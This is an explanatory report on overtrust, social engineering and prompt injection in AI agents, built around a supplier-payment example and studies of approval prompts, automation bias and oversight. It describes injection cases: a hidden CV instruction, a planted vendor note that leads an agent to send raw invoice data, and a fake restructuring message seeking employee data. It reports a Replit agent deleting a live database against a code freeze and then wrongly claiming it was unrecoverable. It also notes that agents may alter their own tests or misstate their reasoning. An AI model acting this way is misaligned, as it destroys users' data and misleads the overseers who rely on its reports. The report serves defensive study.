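# Overtrust and Social Engineering in Deployed AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems

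## Who trusts whom when AI agents act for people

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out a task over several steps. It can send an email, change a file or make a payment itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question and leaves the person to act on the answer. Organisations now use agents for work such as processing invoices, answering customers and writing software.

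Anyone who hands work to an AI agent has to trust it, and the agent in turn acts on messages from other people and sometimes from other agents. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and social engineering means using false claims of identity, authority, urgency or grievance to get a person or an agent to act. Either can lead to a lost payment, a leak or a deleted file.

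The user gives the agent tasks and relies on the results. The operator sets up the agent, grants its access and is responsible for it. In a small business, one person may be both. An outsider is anyone who can reach the agent but has no authority over it. If the agent has an email address, that includes nearly everybody.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, makes it an agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) lists the usual parts: software that turns the model's output into actions, software that feeds observations back to the model, connections to outside tools, and memory.

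The agent works in a loop. The scaffolding gives the model its instructions and the task. The model writes a short plan and names a tool, such as mailbox search. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then revises the plan and names the next tool, until it writes that the task is complete. The agent may also store notes, which the scaffolding can retrieve later in the task or weeks afterwards.

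Reid and colleagues distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance, while an agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read. This flexibility is the main reason to use an agent, but it also means that a document the agent is only processing can change what the agent does.

Everything the agent reads reaches the model as text in one context, which is the text the model works from at each step. The context includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, the stored notes, the tool results and the stranger's email. Databases once had a comparable problem called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Parameterised queries solved this by fixing beforehand which part of a request is data, so that the database can never run that part as a command. Britain's National Cyber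 Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it inherently separates data from instructions.

Developers try to add the separation afterwards by training models to tell instructions from data or by building detectors for suspicious text. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports the NCSC's caution that all such methods lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it. OpenAI seems similarly doubtful. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. A model may well give a stranger's email less weight than its operator's instructions, but this is a trained tendency, and nobody can guarantee it the way a database engineer can guarantee a parameterised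 query.

### An invoice system and its three links

In a multi-agent system, several agents pass each other messages, tasks or stored information. In a common design, an orchestrator, which is itself an agent or a program, divides a task and assigns the parts to more specialised agents, often called sub-agents. Reid and colleagues point out that the sub-agents generally cannot see the whole task, so a poor division of the work affects everything that follows. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, add two features that matter for trust: the agents share persistent memory, and they use tools on authority delegated to them.

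A small firm might use such a system to pay its suppliers. When a bill arrives by email, the orchestrator hands it to a reading agent, which extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the due date and the bank account, and writes them into a shared record. A checking agent compares the record with the purchase order and the bank details on file, then adds a note that the bill is in order. A paying agent prepares the transfer and sends the bookkeeper an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it. The bookkeeper presses "approve" and the payment goes out. The firm's owner, who set up the system, is the operator, and the bookkeeper is the user.

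**Person to agent.** The bookkeeper sees a few lines of summary and probably not the bill itself, so her approval depends on the summary being accurate. After some months of correct payments, she will probably read it less closely.

**Agent to outsider.** The reading agent takes in a document that anyone could have written. It cannot disregard everything outsiders write, because a supplier is the right source for its own prices. But the same page may also contain statements about matters the supplier has no authority to decide, such as whether the firm should skip a check.

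**Agent to agent.** The paying agent works from a note in the shared record and never reads the bill itself. It may accept a request from a fellow agent that it would refuse from a stranger. Reid and colleagues say that an agent typically treats another agent's flawed result as valid and builds on it, where a human colleague might have questioned it. They wrote in July 2025 about systems in which one organisation controls every agent, so this weakness can arise even when no agent is hostile.

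The paying agent "trusts" a message here in the loose sense that it acts on the message without verifying it. The word implies nothing about an inner attitude. Reid and colleagues similarly qualify "planning", which they use for outputs that would count as planning if a person had produced them.

A single fraud can involve all three links. *Agentic Security*, a set of slides (Sotiropoulos, 2026), gives a hypothetical example. Someone plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant relies on that entry when it verifies a supplier payment, then reports that the payment meets policy requirements, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. The employee is not obviously careless, because the assistant has performed some kind of check and the employee never sees the false entry behind it.

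### Trust, reliance and calibration

Engineers and psychologists were studying misplaced trust in machines decades before language models existed, mostly in aircraft, ships and factories. The definitions in general use come from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour. Trust guides it but does not fully determine it, since workload, time pressure and self-confidence also play a part. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. A bookkeeper with forty prompts waiting may approve a payment she has doubts about, so a high rate of approvals does not by itself show a high level of trust.

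Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust against the system's capability. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it, and distrust below it. Suppose the checking agent catches nine in ten altered account numbers. A bookkeeper who acts as though it catches all of them overtrusts it, and one who acts as though it catches half distrusts it.

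Both errors cause harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley had given the two errors their standard names in 1997, calling over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse." Misuse leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions.

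According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one bill in a thousand is fraudulent, and the checking agent flags every fraudulent bill along with 2 per cent of the honest ones. For every thousand bills, the bookkeeper receives about 21 warnings, and only one is real. She could reasonably conclude that warnings usually mean nothing, and might then dismiss the real one. Making the system more cautious can therefore lead people to ignore it.

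Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for how this affects the people who remain, whose role then becomes a by-product of the design. A bookkeeper whose job has shrunk to pressing "approve" would fit this description fairly well.

Calibrating trust in a language-model agent is harder than calibrating trust in an autopilot, partly because the agent's abilities are uneven. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises market trends without fault but cannot read graphs reliably. This unevenness misleads people because they are used to judging other people, in whom related skills usually go together. It helps to trust a system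 to different degrees for its different functions, which Lee and See call functional specificity. For example, if an agent has read three hundred typed bills correctly, that is a good reason to trust it with the next typed bill but a poor reason to trust it with a handwritten one.

The other reason is that outsiders can change the conditions. A track record measures reliability only on the bills that have come in so far. If somebody starts sending bills designed to deceive the system, it may be far less reliable on them. The bookkeeper's well-calibrated trust can then become overtrust, even though everything she has seen still supports it.

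### Social engineering and prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material that an agent reads as data, and the agent follows them. It often accompanies social engineering, but either can occur alone. The Record relays an NCSC example in which a job applicant hides a line of text in a CV that orders the screening system to approve the CV. This is prompt injection without social engineering, because the line does not pretend to come from the employer and gives no reason. If it works, it is because the model treats a sentence in a document as a command.

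Now suppose the small firm receives a letter, on what looks like a supplier's letterhead, stating that the supplier has changed banks. An agent that updates the bank details has fallen for social engineering without prompt injection. The letter contains no command to any machine, and the agent correctly read it as data but accepted a false claim of identity. A human clerk could make the same mistake just as easily.

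OpenAI has described an attack that combined prompt injection with social engineering. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Prompt Injection Defenses Use Social Engineering Framework* (2026), the message imitated corporate communications about a restructuring and tried to get an agent to collect employee data and send it to an outside address. The instructions were in material the agent was reading for its user, and they came with a plausible business reason. LLMBase gives the success rate as 50 per cent, but this is a second-hand figure for one attack that OpenAI chose as an example, so it does not show how often such attacks succeed in general.

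Sources disagree about whether prompt injection should be treated as social engineering. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes all prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, which would include the CV as well. The company's experience probably contributed to this view. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple overrides. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. The NCSC's analysis offers one reason to agree with that objection. Language models have no built-in distinction between reading an order and being given one, whereas a person who falls for a scam still knows the difference.

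The distinction matters because the defences differ. A filter that looks for hidden commands will pass the letter about the new bank because it contains none. Calling the supplier would expose the letter but would not catch a hidden line in a CV.

According to The Record, the NCSC prefers to treat prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem. A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of a party who has none. The paying agent can move the firm's money but the sender of a bill cannot, so the sender's best way to get the money is through the agent. The forged letter also fits this description. The traditional remedies for confused deputies do not carry over to language models.

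### How OWASP classes these failures

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for agents on 9 December 2025. The list credits more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). Four of its ten classes of risk relate most directly to the three links. The descriptions below follow Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, and the right-hand column applies them to the small firm.

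| OWASP class | What fails | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | Outside text steers the agent towards someone else's objective | Hidden text in a bill redirects the reading agent |
| Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) | Agents accept messages without verifying the sender or the content | A forged "in order" note reaches the paying agent |
| Cascading failures (ASI08) | One fault spreads through agents that act on each other's output | A misread account number enters the supplier file and misdirects later payments |
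| Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | A person approves a harmful action because the agent's account seems authoritative | The bookkeeper approves because the prompt reports a passed check |

The classes overlap. Sotiropoulos's example of human-agent trust exploitation, the fraudulent supplier payment, begins with a planted memory, which belongs to a separate class (ASI06). Not every class requires an attacker. In his example of a cascade, a security agent may simply mistake ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents then accept the alert and shut down working systems. It is less clear whether human-agent trust exploitation requires an attacker. Sotiropoulos defines it by attackers who exploit users' overtrust, while SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, describes agents themselves exploiting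 people's deference to authority and apparent expertise.

Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems and ranked OWASP's agentic work first, at 65.3 per cent coverage. The ranking depends on the quality of the list, which they compiled with the help of generative AI and an expert reviewer. They also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any single category, which seems inconsistent with 65.3 per cent overall unless the percentage counts partial coverage.

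A place in the Top 10 reflects expert judgement about a risk's importance, not how often it occurs. In the launch post for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that the risks are not theoretical, and they name an incident or a demonstrated attack for six of the ten classes. They name none for insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures or human-agent trust exploitation. SC Media reports that the full OWASP document cites cases from 2025 in which malicious agents inserted into open directories intercepted sensitive data. Those cases would support the inter-agent communication class, but the other two still rest on hypothetical examples like the supplier payment and the false alert.

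## Why people check an agent's work less over time

The frauds that OWASP classes as human-agent trust exploitation depend on a person who approves without looking closely. People rarely start out that way. The bookkeeper in the invoice system probably reads the first bills in full, then checks less and less, in steps that each seem reasonable.

### How checking declines

Suppose an agent that pays bills gets one payment in 200 wrong. There is about a 61 per cent chance that its first hundred payments are all correct, so most bookkeepers who checked them would find no errors. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues report, people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they behave with it later.

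Checking also takes effort and rarely finds anything. On average, she finds one error in every 200 checks, which take nearly seven hours. After a few weeks she might decide to open only one bill in ten. Over the next 2,000 payments the system makes about ten errors, and she can expect to find one of them. An unpaid supplier will complain about another, but a supplier who was paid twice may keep quiet. If she divides the one error she found by all 2,000 payments instead of the 200 she checked, the system looks ten times as reliable as it is. That seems a good reason to check even less, but the less she checks, the fewer errors she finds that would show her she should check more.

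She could avoid the mistake by counting errors only among the 200 bills she opened. Even then, she has a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If two minutes of her time cost the firm £1 and a typical error costs it £100, the expected loss on each unchecked payment is 50 pence, and she is right to leave most of them unchecked. If a typical error sends £5,000 to a thief, the expected loss is £25 and she should open every bill. She can learn little from daily experience about which case she is in, because almost all payments go well. Over-reliance means checking less than the odds and the stakes justify, so a low rate of checking isn't enough to show it.

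The amount of code to check has grown quickly. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues in which one practitioner reported that their weekly output had risen from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another described a backlog of unreviewed changes that built up because agents produced code faster than people could review it.

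### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists use two terms for what happens to the bookkeeper, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is not monitoring an automated system closely enough, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately before Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each.

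Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. The main reason to use an AI agent is to free a person for other work, so using one tends to create these conditions. A bookkeeper who only watched the invoice system would be less prone to complacency, but the firm would gain little from the system.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the bookkeeper doesn't notice an altered account number that the checking agent also overlooked. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation. The bookkeeper would make one if she agreed to the system's recommendation to pay a bill she had already paid, although the earlier payment was on her screen. Switching off the approval prompts would remove the recommendations and most of her opportunities for errors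 of commission, but errors of omission would remain and probably increase.

Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They also report that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Telling a firm's bookkeeper to check an agent's work carefully therefore probably won't help much.

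Much of this research used aviation and monitoring tasks. Bengio and colleagues find evidence of automation bias with AI as well, including in medical diagnosis. They describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants annotated material with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. Both results fit the bookkeeper's case, but the participants were judging suggestions, whereas she oversees a system that acts over many months. Bengio and colleagues also say that the size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, and that long-term evidence is lacking. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the individual steps in the decline of her checking than for the decline as a whole.

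### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Usage records show more directly how people's behaviour changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to full auto-approval. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

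More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

One reading is that many successes have led users to overtrust the agent and stop looking at individual actions, so that over 90 per cent of turns now run without interruption. The other reading, which Anthropic favours, is that experienced users have moved from approving steps to supervising whole runs, and step in when something goes wrong. The idea has a long history in engineering, where directing an automated system without operating it by hand is called "supervisory control". *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) uses Thomas Sheridan's supervisory control framework to study developers who oversee coding agents.

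Some of the data support the view that checking less can be reasonable supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the agent really improved that much, some reduction in checking was justified. However, the company used Claude to judge whether the tasks succeeded, so the evidence of improvement depends partly on an AI system's assessment.

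The reasons for interruptions are less reassuring, since perhaps only a third look like an overseer correcting the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, again classified by Claude, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Smaller shares came from users who already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

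The rise may also have more ordinary causes. Anthropic points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approvals. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Some of the increase from 5 to 9 per cent may therefore reflect users making the same objections by interrupting instead of refusing.

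Neither rate measures whether people catch errors. Suppose 10 turns in 100 contain a serious error and a user interrupts 9 of the 100. Her interruption rate is 9 per cent whether she catches eight of the errors, which would be good supervision, or only one.

To tell whether users are growing too trusting or only changing how they supervise, researchers would need to know which turns contained errors, perhaps by planting harmless ones, and measure the share users caught in time. They would have to count both refusals at prompts and interruptions, and compare tasks of similar difficulty. They would also have to follow the same people over time, because those who reach 750 sessions may have been comfortable with auto-approval from the start, and more cautious users may have quit earlier. The share of errors caught should fall with experience if overtrust is growing, but hold steady or rise if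 users are only supervising differently, even as they approve fewer individual steps.

Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in interpreting people's behaviour as supervision. It also concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Willison, a software developer, similarly writes on his weblog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not produce safe behaviour. Both may well be right about approvals, but that doesn't show that whatever replaces approvals is working.

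### Shortcuts among developers

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who use software agents. Most of the developers never made a point of looking at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at all mostly glanced. The paper suggests this was because they had divided their work into small tasks, so each run was short and they could inspect the result afterwards.

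The developers therefore did most of their checking after the run, and they took shortcuts. One was to assume that the agent had followed its plan, and to accept the code if the plan looked sound. But an agent can depart from its plan, and the developers knew that its explanations of its own behaviour were unreliable. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 per cent of the time, and that it sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

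Another shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. If the agent also wrote the tests, the code and the tests can share the same misunderstanding of the task, and the code will pass. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* adds that coding agents may modify their own tests.

The developers had practical reasons for these habits. They found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it, and one compared it to reading another person's handwriting. They also had to start checking again after every correction, because an agent told to fix one thing might have changed several others. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping. They eventually judged them imperfect but necessary, which seems fair, though shortcuts let through the same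 errors whatever the reason for taking them.

Knowing about the risk does not seem to make people want to check much more. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

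Other evidence suggests that professionals remain in control. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. Its main finding is that they do not "vibe code", meaning accept what the agent writes with little review. One of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reads and approves every line of serious work, while others let agents run almost freely on prototypes. Matching scrutiny to stakes in this way would be good calibration. But these developers are experienced, and they may describe their reviewing as more careful than it is. Twelve of the 17 interviewees also work at Microsoft, as the interviewers do. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people in other fields to have more trouble, and a bookkeeper, for example, has no test suite to run against a payment.

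### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a more pessimistic argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They start from a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system takes over more of the work, its human operator gets less practice but must still handle the rare, difficult cases that require the most skill.

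Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make this worse. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than a person can follow. It also asks for approval so often that the person stops paying attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue. The person also does less of the underlying work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to judge it.

They add that training may create a feedback loop, though they offer no measurement of one in a deployed system. Developers often train models on human feedback and evaluate deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If developers count that approval as a success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less careful. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as developers measure approval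 and overseers sometimes approve poor work.

The evidence that skills decline is stronger, though still indirect. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites work by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. When the participants later had to extend that code without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. Both studies measured how well people worked alone, which is related to, but not the same as, how well they catch an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on the developers' shortcuts described above, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent.

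The most serious objection Mitchell and colleagues consider is that people will adapt. Users learned roughly how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, and they may learn the same about agents. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users fits this view, though as explained above it fits others too. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder, but not that people can't learn to do it. They also argue, more convincingly, that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, so a user who has learned one model's weaknesses may have to start again with the next. The finding that practice does not eliminate complacency also counts against the objection, although it comes from studies of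 older and simpler machines.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend training overseers to read output sceptically and to notice when their own attention is flagging, but training did little to reduce automation bias in the earlier experiments. Their other proposals include compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, and reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. These look more promising because they do not depend on the overseer being alert.

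They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer notices. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar idea called "reliance drills". For the small firm, this would restore the feedback the bookkeeper lost when she began to open fewer bills. If the owner planted one false bill each week and stopped the payment before it left the bank, the bookkeeper would soon learn how many she was missing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could also use for other purposes, such as performance reviews.

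### How operators over-rely on agents

Users over-rely on an agent through many small decisions, while operators often do so through a few settings chosen when the agent was installed. One such setting is broad standing access, which means wide-ranging permissions that stay in force between tasks. Giving the paying agent full use of the firm's bank account is quicker than working out which suppliers it needs to pay and up to what amount. If the permissions are too narrow, a payment fails the same day and somebody complains. Permissions that are too broad cause no trouble until something goes badly wrong, so the operator gets as little feedback as the bookkeeper does.

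Users may be unable to correct these choices. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had set up the agent and probably chosen the model. A second had barely changed the default controls, but a third kept a list of things the agent must never delete.

In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from operators using its public API, Anthropic estimates that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and that 73 per cent had some human involvement. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these classifications from limited context and tended to overestimate human involvement. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks but 67 per cent for complex ones, which are harder to follow.

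Many operators would like a second agent or model to do the checking. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a classifier to review actions that its fixed rules do not settle. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 per cent of chats that use the classifier are interrupted at least once, so it seldom interrupts users. To judge whether to trust it, an operator would also need to know how many harmful actions it lets through. Without that figure, the operator sees only that the classifier rarely reports a problem.

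Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists twelve forms of over-reliance that could arise when agents test software. One is trusting that another agent has carried out a delegated check correctly. He illustrates it with a hypothetical industrial control system whose requirements have changed. Agent A rewrites the tests and asks Agent B to check how the inputs interact. Agent B reports no failures, but it has examined only single interactions. Agent C notices that an important combination remains untested, but a summary obscures this, so the engineer sees a clean result. Enoiu describes the list as a starting point for research.

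His list also includes the assumption that an agent will ask for help when it needs it. This assumption has some basis, since Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but the company cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, without asking him. The customer, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, and had been building an application with the agent for more than a week. According to his public posts, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. Afterward the agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback and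 recovered it.

Lemkin relied on an instruction to prevent changes, and a model may fail to follow instructions. A permission that blocked changes to the database would have worked however the model interpreted the conversation.

The agent was also working on an unfinished application with access to live data. Software teams usually test changes in a staging environment, a copy of the system where mistakes do not affect real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases and working on staging environments.

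After the deletion, Lemkin first learned about the damage from the agent that had caused it. If he had accepted its statement that a rollback would not work, he might have lost the data for good. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the case among irreversible errors, which is consistent with the agent's statement, even though the rollback worked.

Lemkin and Replit shared the operator's responsibilities. Lemkin decided what to build and to keep real records in it, while Replit's defaults determined what the agent could access. He could have used test data until the application was finished. But closer attention to approval prompts would not have saved the database, because the agent never asked him to approve the command.

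## What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

When an agent asks for approval, the protection depends on what a person can learn from the prompt and whether they still read it.

### What a prompt shows and leaves out

A coding agent's approval prompt usually shows a command with options to allow or refuse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in production show the raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information. Some agents show a before-and-after view of the change, but mainly for file edits.

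A command names a program to run but doesn't show what the program will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out generated files and rebuild a project. The agent proposes the same command in two projects. One project's build file defines "clean" as deleting files that the software can regenerate, while the other's definition also deletes the source code and its history. The two approval prompts are identical, so reading them more carefully would not reveal the difference.

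*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to user review. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some involved both. The paper argues that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

An approval prompt can describe an action fully and still mislead, because the harm may lie in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may use email, and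 the file name is ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of where the file's contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) lists a failure similar to a cumulative violation, in which an agent reads sensitive data, sends it out and erases the traces through separate tool calls that each look benign.

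A full log would contain the evidence, but the reviewer would have to find the relevant entries and connect them. Hossain and colleagues built an interface that finds and connects these entries for the reviewer. It quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and shows in one statement that the agent would send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. It also links to the events behind that statement. The interface does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge it.

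The facts always come from a separate recorder rather than the agent's own account. Whenever the agent writes a file, the software lists the file's inputs, and everything that went into those inputs, as its ancestors. Under this cautious rule, a report that drew on raw rows counts as descended from them even if it contains only totals.

To test the interface, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. Every volunteer judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

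| Interface | What the reviewer sees | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool's exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The original restriction and every event as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence statement | The same facts as the log, connected | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

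Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Adding a statement that connected the facts reduced harmful approvals from 39 to 29 out of 120, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement may therefore have no benefit over a good log except speed. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with or without the statement.

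Half the requests in this experiment were harmful, which probably kept the volunteers alert. In ordinary use, people see many requests and harmful ones are rare.

### Approval fatigue and Anthropic's experiment

The approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe has a precedent in browser warnings. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people paid less attention to these warnings after seeing them repeatedly.

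Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93 per cent. Neither post explains the rise, which could reflect less careful users, a better agent or a different sample.

A high approval rate by itself is little evidence that people review carelessly. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But people may reject a plan just to improve it, which they have less reason to do with a single command.

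The company's experiment measures attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

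Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, a model that reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers had refused only six, compared with about 16 expected if their misses were unrelated to the classifier's. Having a tired person review the commands the classifier allows would therefore add very little.

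Anthropic published these results to justify a new default in its own product. The testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them careless, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The post doesn't say how the researchers chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent reflects which testers got that far rather than fatigue.

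More importantly, the post gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. The closest figure is from Anthropic's March post, which reports that the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's own staff. That test used an earlier version of the classifier and different commands.

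Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task, and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks off, which fits the earlier finding that users auto-approve more as they gain experience. Without a classifier, the agent's actions in these sessions would get no review.

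### When a prompt is worth its cost

An approval prompt is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the harm, L is the loss a refusal would prevent, and c is the cost of one review. In this illustration, p is 0.001, L is $5,000 and c is $0.25, the cost of half a minute at $30 an hour. Only the values of d come from Anthropic's experiment. Early in a session, d is 17 per cent, so the expected benefit of a review is 0.001 × 0.17 × $5,000, or $0.85, more than three times its cost. After 50 prompts, d is 5 per cent and the expected benefit is $0.25, which only just covers the cost. At that point, a prompt is not worthwhile for a harm that is less likely or less costly than this one.

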